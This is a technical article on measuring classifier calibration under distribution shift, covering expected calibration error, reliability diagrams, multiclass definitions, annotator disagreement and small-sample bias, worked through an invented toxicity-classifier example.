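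A positive correlation between in-domain and OOD accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In a version of CivilComments, it was around −0.3 on a subset of about half the comments. The largest comparable subset in PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, was only 6% of the images.

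The researchers selected these subsets for their negative correlation, so the correlation could be due to chance. To check this, they chose each subset using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative even when the two sets of models had different types of architecture. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often.

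The subsets are hard to use, however. Finding them took hundreds or thousands of trained models per dataset, and for most datasets Salaudeen and colleagues couldn't reliably describe in words what the selected examples had in common. The reversal also did not appear in models trained on images and captions and then tested without further training. That may be because the original test sets resembled these models' training data no more closely than the new ones did, or because the training data already included both.

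Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the positive trend between in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy is common partly because of how researchers choose benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks they audited showed the trend, which they attribute to shifts that leave misleading features predictive of the label. If they are right, the trend on existing benchmarks is weak evidence about accuracy at a new site where such a feature no longer predicts the label.

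Developers can estimate accuracy on the new site from the classifier's outputs, without labels, but the estimate can be too high. A simple method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as mean confidence does. In the running example, mean confidence falls from 93% to 91%, so the method predicts 90% accuracy on the new site, but the true accuracy is 84%. For comments about the religious group, it predicts 91%, but the true accuracy is 78%. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, several based on confidence, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. Most predicted performance well under synthetic corruption but generally failed on natural shifts.

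### Is there a similar trend for calibration?

Developers could still do without calibration tests on new data if in-domain ECE predicted OOD ECE as closely as in-domain accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy. Su and colleagues' results on ImageNet-25 allow a small check. Their five networks had ECEs between 2.1 and 8.4 points on familiar subtypes and between 21.2 and 33.8 on unseen ones. The vision transformer had the highest ECE on both and ConvNeXt-T the second highest, but the other three networks ranked in a different order on unseen subtypes. Five networks are too few to establish a trend.

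The level of expected calibration error (ECE) carried over less well from familiar to unseen subtypes. ResNet-50's ECE on familiar subtypes was 2.5 points in ImageNet-25 and 10.3 in iNat-25, but on unseen subtypes its ECE was slightly higher in ImageNet-25 than in iNat-25.

Researchers have found a relation between calibration and accuracy on the same data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, over a wide enough range of shifts, ECE rises with the error rate. For some families of models, a power law fits well:

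ECE ≈ a · (error rate)^k

Some relation like this is expected, because noise in a model's predictions increases both its error rate and its calibration error. The values of a and k differ between model families, so two models with the same accuracy can still differ in calibration. To use the formula on a new site, developers would also need the error rate there. Measuring it takes labels, and they could use those same labels to measure calibration directly.

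The relation between accuracy and calibration also depends on the models compared. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found a strong rank correlation between accuracy and ECE among the 1,000 most accurate models in its collection, but not among the top 4,000. In the iNat-25 results, ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate network on unseen species, at 69.6%, but its ECE of 19.9 points was more than double that of AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 61.2% and an ECE of 9.1.

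Calibration may help predict accuracy on new domains. Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated on several domains at once does not rely on misleading features. Training or adjusting models to be calibrated across domains improved their performance on unseen domains in four WILDS datasets and Colored MNIST. Developers with data from several sites therefore have a reason to check calibration at each site, even if they care mainly about accuracy.

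### When accuracy matters more

Low calibration error is not enough either. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) notes that random guessing can achieve zero calibration error. The constant classifier from the first section, which predicts the site's overall toxicity rate for every comment, is also perfectly calibrated but never catches a toxic comment. Moderators would prefer the developers' classifier, even though it is overconfident by 7 points on the other site.

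Accuracy also limits how overconfident a classifier can be. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so a classifier with 84% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 16 percentage points, and one with 95% accuracy by at most 5.

Accuracy alone is the right measure for some uses. If the other site has no human moderators, the software has to act on all 4,000 comments. If deleting a harmless comment is also as bad as leaving a toxic one up, A and B are equally good, because each makes 640 mistakes.

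## Calibration error: definitions and a worked calculation

On the other site, the toxicity classifier's mean confidence is 91% and its accuracy is 84%. That 7-point difference is an average over all 4,000 comments, so a moderator can't use it to judge how far to trust a prediction made with 60% or 98% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence and then averages the differences.

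To compute it, sort the predictions into M bins by confidence. Let N be the total number of predictions, n_m the number in bin m, conf_m their mean confidence and acc_m the share that are correct:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

With two classes, confidence lies between 50% and 100%, so five equal bins are each 10 percentage points wide. The bin values below are invented to match the overall accuracy and mean confidence above.

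| Confidence | Comments | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 124 | 55% | 62% | −7 points |
| 60–70% | 200 | 136 | 65% | 68% | −3 points |
| 70–80% | 400 | 276 | 76% | 69% | +7 points |
| 80–90% | 400 | 304 | 88% | 76% | +12 points |
| 90–100% | 2,800 | 2,520 | 98% | 90% | +8 points |

ECE = (200 × 7 + 200 × 3 + 400 × 7 + 400 × 12 + 2,800 × 8) / 4,000 = 8.0 points

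The top bin contributes 5.6 of the 8 points because it holds 70% of the comments. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure comes from a sample. It tends to be too high on small test sets.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here the points at 55% and 65% lie slightly above the diagonal, and the other three lie below it. For example, predictions made with 88% confidence are right about 76% of the time.

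Each point belongs at the mean confidence of its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting it at the bin's centre instead can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier appear to be off by half the bin's width. In the table, the top bin's centre is 95% but its mean confidence is 98%, so plotting the point at the centre would make the gap look like 5 percentage points instead of 8.

The diagram should also show how many predictions each point represents, for example with a histogram underneath. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds error bars of one standard error. For the 60–70% bin, the standard error is 3.3 points, so its 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. For the top bin, it is only 0.6 points.

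Many diagrams put the probability of one class on the horizontal axis, such as the probability that a comment is toxic. The axis then runs from 0% to 100%, and points above the diagonal can also mean overconfidence. If a classifier assigns some comments a 5% probability of being toxic and 15% of them are toxic, the point lies above the diagonal, but the classifier was overconfident that the comments were harmless. An overconfident classifier's points typically lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

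The two kinds of diagram can give different ECEs, even with two classes. At 80% confidence, the classifier in the first section was right on 70% of its "toxic" predictions and 90% of its "not toxic" predictions. Its ECE is zero if the bins use confidence and 10 points if they use the probability of toxicity.

### The signed gap

ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose another classifier is underconfident by 5 points in every bin on its own site and overconfident by 5 points in every bin on a new one. Its ECE is 5 points on both sites, so a team that reported only ECE would conclude that the shift had not affected calibration. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, changes from −5 to +5 points.

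The sign also determines the repair. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains that an overconfident classifier needs a higher temperature and an underconfident one a lower temperature. The consequences of the error also depend on its sign. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a released model that was underconfident, with an accuracy of 76.7% and a mean confidence of 55.3%. A system that passes low-confidence cases to a human would pass on too many with this model, which costs money but doesn't let errors through unnoticed.

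That model was underconfident in every bin, and its ECE was 21.4 points with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width and with bins of equal size. The binning made no difference because ECE equals the size of the signed gap whenever every bin errs in the same direction. When some bins err in opposite directions, ECE is larger than the signed gap, as in the worked example, where ECE is 8.0 points and the signed gap is 7.0.

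The signed gap can be close to zero when large errors cancel. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the overall gap was only 2.7 points, but for one category of decisions, the model was overconfident by 23 points on the 240 items where its confidence was above 80%. Developers therefore need both the overall gap and the gaps within categories and confidence ranges.

*V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error of a two-class classifier into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The same split can be applied to the table, where the three overconfident bins contribute 7.5 points and the two underconfident bins contribute 0.5. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap.

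Neither number reflects errors that cancel inside a bin, like those on political arguments and jokes in the first section. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with the class frequencies among similar inputs. The result depends on how one defines similarity. If the groups are known, it's simpler to compute the signed gap for each one.

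### Other bins and other averages

The table uses equal-width bins, which put most of the comments in one bin. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, here 800. Ovadia and colleagues note that this makes the estimation error about the same in every bin. The crowded top of the range also gets several bins, which helps a team choose between thresholds of 95% and 98%.

The disadvantage of equal-mass bins is that they become wide where predictions are sparse. Here, the lowest bin holds all 800 comments with confidence below 80%, with a mean confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 67%. Its single gap of 1 point replaces the gaps of −7, −3 and +7. If the classifier is overconfident in each of the other four equal-mass bins, its ECE is now 7.0 points instead of 8.0, for the same predictions. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, so a published ECE means little without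 the number and type of bins. To compare two sites, it seems best to use the same bin edges for both, fixed on in-domain data.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 12 points. It is meant for uses where one badly miscalibrated range of confidence could do serious harm, even if the average gap is small. But if a bin contains only one prediction, made at 97% confidence and wrong, its gap is 97 points and would become the MCE. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves MCE out of its evaluation because sparse bins make it unstable. Developers who report MCE should set a minimum number of predictions per bin.

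A third option is to square the gaps before averaging and take the square root at the end. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, gives a formula that covers this and ECE:

error_p = (Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓp calibration error equals ECE when p = 1, and is 8.2 points for the table when p = 2. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so it suits cases where one gap of 20 points is worse than two of 10. As p grows, the result approaches MCE. The squared version is also useful in theory because a squared calibration error is one component of the Brier score, a measure of probability forecasts.

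### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers often summarise miscalibration with two numbers that need no bins. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fit a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the predicted probabilities:

log-odds of the event = a + b · (predicted log-odds)

*Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* describes the usual procedure, in which the calibration slope is the fitted value of b, and the calibration intercept is the value of a fitted with b fixed at 1. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

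Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain how to read the calibration intercept and slope. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. For a two-class classifier, this pattern appears as overconfidence in a diagram of class probabilities. The intercept concerns the probability of one named event, so it does not measure overconfidence. For example, a toxicity classifier that overestimates toxicity everywhere is too sure of its "toxic" predictions and not sure enough of its "not toxic" ones.

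In one of their examples, researchers developed a model of coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested it under distribution shift, on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept in Innsbruck was −1.04, which means that the actual odds of disease were on average about a third of the predicted odds. The slope was 0.63, which means that if the model gave one patient nine times the odds of another, the real ratio was about four. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than at the original centres (31%), so the difference in base rates alone would have led the model to underestimate risk.

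A model that overestimates risk can nearly double the number of people selected for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men, and the one that overestimated risk selected 206.

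The intercept and slope are most useful for small samples. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and consider it defensible to use only the intercept and slope in smaller datasets. If 60 of the 300 comments about the religious group are toxic, as in the earlier invented example, the developers have too few toxic comments for a precise curve. But a straight line can't capture every kind of miscalibration, so an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee that the curve is close to the diagonal.

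### Three definitions for three or more classes

With more than two classes, the definition of calibration depends on which predicted probabilities have to be right. The classifier assigns probability p_k(x) to class k on input x, and Y is the true class.

- Top-label calibration: P(Y = predicted class | confidence = c) = c, for every c.
- Classwise calibration: P(Y = k | p_k(x) = s) = s, for every class k and every s.
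- Full calibration: P(Y = k | p(x) = q) = q_k, for every class k and every complete list of probabilities q.

Top-label calibration, called "confidence calibration" in the first section, is what the usual ECE measures. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class.

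Suppose a classifier sorts abusive comments into insults, threats and obscenity, and gives 100 comments the same probabilities (invented figures).

| | Insult | Threat | Obscenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Actual share | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The classifier predicts "insult" at 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it is top-label calibrated. It is not classwise calibrated, because threats are three times as common as it predicts. A team that sends every comment with a threat probability above 20% to a specialist would miss all 30 threats.

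Classwise ECE computes a separate ECE for each class and averages them. Here the three values are 0, 20 and 20 points, so classwise ECE is 13.3 points while the usual ECE is zero. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) proposed the measure and found that, after temperature scaling, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was nearly top-label calibrated but far from classwise calibrated.

Classwise ECE shrinks as the number of classes grows. The mean predicted probabilities add up to 100% across classes, and so do the actual class frequencies, so the gaps between them can total at most 200 points. With 1,000 classes, the average gap therefore can't exceed 0.2 points. Classwise ECE is only comparable between tasks with the same number of classes. A team that cares about threats should report the ECE for threats separately.

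A classifier can be both top-label and classwise calibrated without being fully calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius et al., 2019) gives an example with six equally common forecasts for three classes. Two of them, (10%, 30%, 60%) and (10%, 60%, 30%), give the first class a probability of 10%. That class occurs 20% of the time after one forecast and never after the other. The average is 10%, which matches the forecast probability, so these errors don't violate classwise calibration.

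Full calibration matters when the right action depends on the less likely classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose classifier gives a 90% probability to a clear road and the other 10% either to a person or to an animal. The confidence is the same in both cases, but the car might need to react differently. Full calibration is hard to measure because bins must cover every combination of probabilities, and most would be empty. To draw a diagram for CIFAR-10, Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged its ten classes into three groups.

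Full calibration implies both classwise and top-label calibration, but classwise calibration doesn't imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 predictions that are calibrated for each class, although the 20 made at 40% confidence are right only 35% of the time. They consider such cases rare.

### When annotators disagree

All of these measures need a correct label for each input, so a classifier's calibration is undefined until the developers say what the label stands for. Suppose a test set contains many comments that 60 of 100 annotators call toxic, and a classifier gives each one a 60% probability of being toxic. If the label is the majority vote, every prediction is right, and the classifier appears underconfident by 40 percentage points. If the label is the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator, 60% of the predictions are right, and the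 classifier is perfectly calibrated.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities equal the shares of annotators choosing each class. To test ECE on such a classifier, they used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the part they tested, the annotators' own shares, used as predictions, had an ECE of 25 points. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 14 points.

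Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 3 points but barely brought its predictions closer to the annotators' judgments. Baan and colleagues measured the distance on each example as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each label. The average distance fell only from 26 to 22 points. Scaling left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the annotators almost exactly.

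ChaosNLI is an extreme case because it includes only examples on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Majority labels can still be the right choice. If three moderators vote on every reported comment, the site needs the probability that the majority will call a comment toxic, and ECE with majority labels measures how well calibrated that probability is. The same probability is not an estimate of the share of readers who would find the comment toxic.

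*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026), a single-author preprint, tests how much the choice of labels matters when fitting a temperature. It covers three image networks on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 annotations for each CIFAR-10 test image, and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah ran each of these nine configurations with three random seeds, fitting one temperature to single labels on a validation set and another to the share of annotators who chose each class on half of the test set. Dogah then compared the two temperatures on the other half using a Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' shares.

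The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse score in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language, where annotators disagree more. Isotonic regression, a more flexible way of adjusting probabilities, gave similar results.

The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the two temperatures were also fitted on different examples. If only the labels mattered, the temperature fitted to single labels should have given the lower ECE against majority labels. It gave a higher ECE in five of the six language configurations, for example 24.1 points compared with 4.1 for the smallest model on one part of ChaosNLI. The ambiguous test examples probably needed a higher temperature regardless of which labels were used. Fitting both temperatures on the same half of the test set would separate the effect of the labels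 from the effect of the examples.

Dogah also reports that the difference grew with model size on images and on one part of ChaosNLI. The evidence for language is weak because the largest model was 53% accurate on that part, compared with 75% for the smallest, and on the other part the difference shrank with model size.

Disagreement among annotators can also distort a comparison between sites. Suppose a classifier reproduces the annotators' shares exactly, and on average 95% of annotators agree with the majority on the original site but only 85% on the new one (invented figures). If scored against majority labels, the classifier would appear underconfident by 5 points on the original site and 15 on the new one. If a classifier were overconfident relative to the annotators, the same effect could hide its overconfidence on the new site. To check for this, developers can have several people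 independently label a few hundred comments from each site and keep the individual votes.

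## Estimating calibration error from small test sets

The developers have 10,000 comments from their own site, but only 300 of them mention the religious group. Suppose the classifier were perfectly calibrated on both sets, with all its confidences near 92%. With 15 equal-mass bins, its ECE would still average about 0.8 points on the 10,000 comments and 5 points on the 300. A team comparing the two figures would think calibration was six times worse for the group.

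### The noise floor

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations in either direction add to it. Suppose a bin holds 20 predictions at 92% confidence, and such predictions are right 92% of the time in the long run. If 19 of the 20 are right, the gap is 3 points, and if 17 are right, it is 7 points. The gap can't be zero in this bin, because 92% of 20 is 18.4, which isn't a whole number of predictions.

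For a calibrated bin of m predictions at confidence c, the observed accuracy varies around c with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/m). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so:

expected gap ≈ √(2c(1 − c) / (πm))

The table gives the resulting ECE, or noise floor, for a perfectly calibrated classifier at 92% confidence.

| Test set | 5 equal-mass bins | 15 equal-mass bins |
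|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comments | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 4,000 comments | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 300 comments | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |

Raw ECE is therefore not comparable between test sets of different sizes. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences of a real image network. Across a million simulated test sets of 200 examples each, ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that the bias is largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers. When a classifier is far off, chance rarely changes the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin, so the sampling errors mostly cancel. If the toxicity classifier were overconfident by 14 points in each of 15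 bins of 20 comments, its expected ECE would be about 14.5 points. The bias would be only about half a point, so subtracting the whole 5-point noise floor would overcorrect.

Any method needs many labeled examples to detect a small calibration gap. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, note that distinguishing a frequency of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. They also cite a result that the number of examples needed for full multiclass calibration, under one natural definition, grows exponentially with the number of classes.

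### Errors that coarse bins average out

Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor but can hide real miscalibration. In the previous section, merging three bins turned gaps of −7, −3 and +7 points into a single gap of 1 point.

With unlimited data, this averaging is the only source of bias, so binned ECE can only understate the true error. With limited data, noise also pushes the estimate up. Roelofs and colleagues found that either effect can be the larger one, and that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the size of the test set. Fifteen bins might suit the 10,000 comments but be too many for the 300.

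They also found that equal-mass bins give less biased estimates than equal-width ones. The choice matters less when miscalibration is severe. Su and colleagues found that ECE increased by 5 to 28 points on unseen subtypes. When they recomputed these increases with equal-mass bins, none changed by more than 0.7 points.

### Simulating a calibrated classifier

The simplest way to interpret an ECE is to find out what a calibrated classifier would score on a test set of the same size. For the 300 comments, the developers would:

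1. Keep the classifier's 300 confidences.
2. Mark each prediction as right or wrong at random, with the probability of "right" equal to its confidence.
3. Compute ECE with the same bins as in the real test.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

If all the confidences were close to 92%, the simulated ECEs would average 5 points, and about 95% of them would be below 6.5. ECE can't be smaller than the signed gap, so the real ECE on these comments is at least 14 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

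Simulation is better than the formula when confidences vary. If two thirds of the comments had 99% confidence and one third had 78%, the mean would still be 92%, but the noise floor would be 3.6 points, because accuracy varies less by chance when confidence is near 100%. General bounds help little at this sample size. Barbera and colleagues prove a bound on binned calibration metrics for classifiers that are calibrated among similar inputs. With two classes and 15 bins of 20 comments each, the sampling term in that bound is 42 points at the 95% level.

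Simulation also shows that the signed gap is better than ECE at detecting slight overconfidence that is similar at every level of confidence. On the 10,000 comments, the signed gap of 1 point is almost four standard errors from zero. If the classifier were overconfident by 1 point in every bin, its ECE would average about 1.2 points, only slightly above the 1.1 points that 5% of the simulated ECEs would exceed. ECE is more useful when the classifier is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

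Roelofs and colleagues extend the simulation to miscalibrated classifiers. They fit one curve to the distribution of a network's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence, then generate test sets from both. They know this simulated classifier's true calibration error, so they can subtract it from the average estimate to find the bias at any sample size.

### Debiased estimators

Some estimators try to remove the bias directly. This is easiest for the squared version of calibration error, because chance adds a known amount to each squared gap: on average, the variance of the bin's observed accuracy. *V-ECE* describes an estimator from Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) that subtracts an estimate of this variance:

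debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · [(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)]

Suppose 16 of 20 predictions at 92% confidence are right. The gap is 12 points, or 0.0144 when squared. Subtracting the variance estimate, 0.8 × 0.2 / 19 = 0.0084, leaves 0.0060, which corresponds to a gap of 7.7 points. If 18 of the 20 are right, the result is negative (0.0004 − 0.0047). The developers should keep negative values when they average over bins, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the upward bias. If the final average is negative, they can report zero. The estimator corrects for sampling noise but still misses errors that cancel out within a bin.

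Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins without a fall. They reason that a classifier's true accuracy should rise with its confidence, so any dip is probably noise. In their simulations, this method was less biased than a debiased estimator for miscalibrated classifiers, but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones.

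The paper also tested whether better estimates lead to better decisions. For each of ten image networks, it used each measure to choose among three methods of adjusting probabilities. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the best method for three networks, and choosing by the new measure gave the best method for seven. However, the paper determined which method was best from curves fitted to the same kind of data, and ten networks are a small sample.

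The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is less safe on shifted data. Roelofs and colleagues assume that any shift between their data splits is negligible. On another site, a classifier might be most confident about a slang word that it misunderstands, so accuracy could fall as confidence rises. The method would treat this dip as noise and stop at a small number of bins, and averaging within those bins could hide the problem. Fixing the bins in advance seems safer for out-of-distribution test sets.

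### Bootstrap intervals and equal-sized samples

A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate would vary between samples. The developers draw 300 comments with replacement from the original 300, recompute the estimate, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some authors wrote several of the comments, the developers should resample by author, keeping each author's comments together.

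Resampling the 300 comments would give an interval of roughly 9 to 19 points for the signed gap. For raw ECE, the interval can be badly misleading. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can estimate an estimator's variance but leaves its bias unknown. Resampling also adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, this doubles the variance of each bin's gap and raises the average ECE by a factor of √2, from about 5 points to 7. The whole interval could then lie well above zero, and the developers might mistake it for proof of miscalibration.

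To compare the group with the rest of the site, the developers can use samples of the same size. They draw 300 comments at random from the 9,700 that don't mention the group, compute ECE with the same number of equal-mass bins, and repeat. The repeated draws show how often 300 ordinary comments would look as badly calibrated as the 300 about the group. In the running example, the draws would have an average ECE of about 5 points, compared with at least 14 for the group.

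Bias also depends on the confidences and the true miscalibration, so estimates from samples of equal size can still differ in bias. Estimates from the small samples are also much less precise than those from the full set, so the developers should still report the signed gap on all 9,700 comments.

### Estimators without bins

Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a moving average. As *V-ECE* describes it for two classes, each comment contributes a residual, which is its label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) minus its predicted probability of being toxic. The method places each residual at the comment's predicted probability and spreads it over nearby probabilities with a bell-shaped curve. It then adds up the curves and averages the absolute height of the result. Residuals of opposite sign still cancel if their predictions are close together, but a tiny change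 in a prediction can no longer move it into another bin.

The width of the smoothing curve matters as much as the number of bins does for ECE. Smooth ECE sets the width equal to the error it reports, so a classifier with an error of 5 points gets a curve about 5 points wide. Smooth ECE is guaranteed to be consistent with the distance between a classifier's predictions and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the ordinary calibration error.

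V-ECE gives a lower bound on average. For the most common version of calibration error with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Split the test data into five parts.
2. On four parts, fit a recalibrator, a model that predicts the true probability of toxicity from the classifier's stated one.
3. On the fifth part, check whether the recalibrator would raise or lower each probability.
4. Record the label minus the stated probability if it would raise it, and the stated probability minus the label if it would lower it.
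5. Repeat for each part and average all the recorded values.

Suppose the classifier gives ten held-out comments a 90% probability of being toxic, and seven of them are toxic. If the recalibrator lowers these probabilities, each toxic comment contributes −0.1 and each harmless one 0.9, so the average is 0.2, or 20 points. If it wrongly raises them, the average is −20 points. The recalibrator is fitted without the labels used to score it, so chance patterns in those labels don't inflate the expected result, and its mistakes can only lower it. On a particular test set, the estimate can still be too high by chance. V-ECE also replaces a negative total with zero, which can push the average estimate slightly above the true error when a classifier is almost calibrated.

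*V-ECE* proves that no estimator of this version of calibration error is unbiased, meaning right on average. Suppose a classifier gives every comment a 50% probability of being toxic, and the true share of toxic comments is θ. The classifier's calibration error is |θ − 1/2|. The average value of any estimate from n labels is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, so the average can't equal |θ − 1/2| for every θ, because |θ − 1/2| has a corner at 1/2. The squared error, (θ − 1/2)², is a polynomial, so it can be estimated without bias.

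The tests of V-ECE cover 344 classifiers on tabular data, 176 with two classes. The true calibration error is unknown for real data, so the researchers fitted a separate model to real outcomes, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. With two classes, V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true error. Most estimators fitted and scored on the same data overestimated the true error in more than two thirds of the tests. With more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods tested, but its median estimate was about 70% of the true error.

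The main text reports that V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator for squared error with two classes, but a table in the appendix shows no significant difference. The debiased estimator is much simpler, so it remains a reasonable choice for that measure.

Every test set had at least 900 examples, so the results don't show how well V-ECE would work on 300 comments. A low estimate on such a small set could mean that the classifier is well calibrated or that the recalibrator is poor. V-ECE is therefore more useful for showing that a classifier is miscalibrated than for showing that it is well calibrated.

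Several of the estimators that overestimate calibration error ranked two-class models on the same test set better than V-ECE did. If the estimates are too high by a similar amount for every model, the models' order doesn't change.

### Measures that reward misreporting

However, the bias is not always similar, and a classifier can sometimes get a lower ECE by giving less accurate probabilities. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities always gives the best expected score, which ordinary ECE does not guarantee.

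Suppose the true probabilities of toxicity for 300 randomly drawn comments are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. An ideal classifier that outputs these exact probabilities has an expected ECE of about 7 points with 15 equal-width bins, each holding about 20 comments. A second classifier assigns 50% to every comment, which puts all 300 in one bin and gives an expected ECE of about 2 points. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks better, even though it can't distinguish between comments, because averaging over 300 comments leaves less noise than averaging over 20.

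Lu and colleagues correct this by squaring each bin's gap and multiplying it by the square of the bin's share of the data:

truthful error = Σ_b (n_b / N)² · (observed frequency − mean predicted probability)²

For a fixed set of comments with independent labels, the expected score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from differences between the reported and true probabilities, and is zero if they are equal. The second comes from randomness in the labels and doesn't depend on the reported probabilities. In the example, the ideal classifier now does better, with an expected score of 0.00056 compared with 0.00083 for the constant classifier.

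With three or more classes, applying this formula to confidence isn't enough, because a classifier can lower its estimated calibration error by predicting a less likely class. Suppose the true probabilities are always 50%, 33% and 17%. Predicting the first class at 50% confidence and predicting the second at 33% are both calibrated, but predicting the second class gives a lower estimate because the outcome varies less (0.33 × 0.67 is smaller than 0.5 × 0.5). Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the classifier's error rate divided by the number of test examples. This makes the most likely class the best choice again, and the added term approaches zero as the test set grows.

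They tested the effect on rankings using image networks trained on CIFAR-100, saved at many points during training and then adjusted by temperature scaling. The table shows the rank correlation between classification error and calibration error for one network design. A positive value means more accurate versions tended to have lower calibration error.

| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
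|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Truthful confidence error | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful classwise error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With ordinary ECE, whether the more accurate versions look better or worse calibrated depends on the number of bins. The classwise measure, which averages the truthful error over all classes, gives almost the same ranking at each bin count. The confidence measure is more stable than ordinary ECE but still changes considerably.

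Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the incentive to misreport. The noise floor may also help explain it. With 5,000 test images, 2,000 bins hold 2.5 images each on average, so ECE is largely noise. That noise is greater for less confident networks, which after temperature scaling are mostly the less accurate ones. With five bins there is much less noise, so the ranking probably depends more on the miscalibration left after temperature scaling, which is not necessarily lower for more accurate networks.

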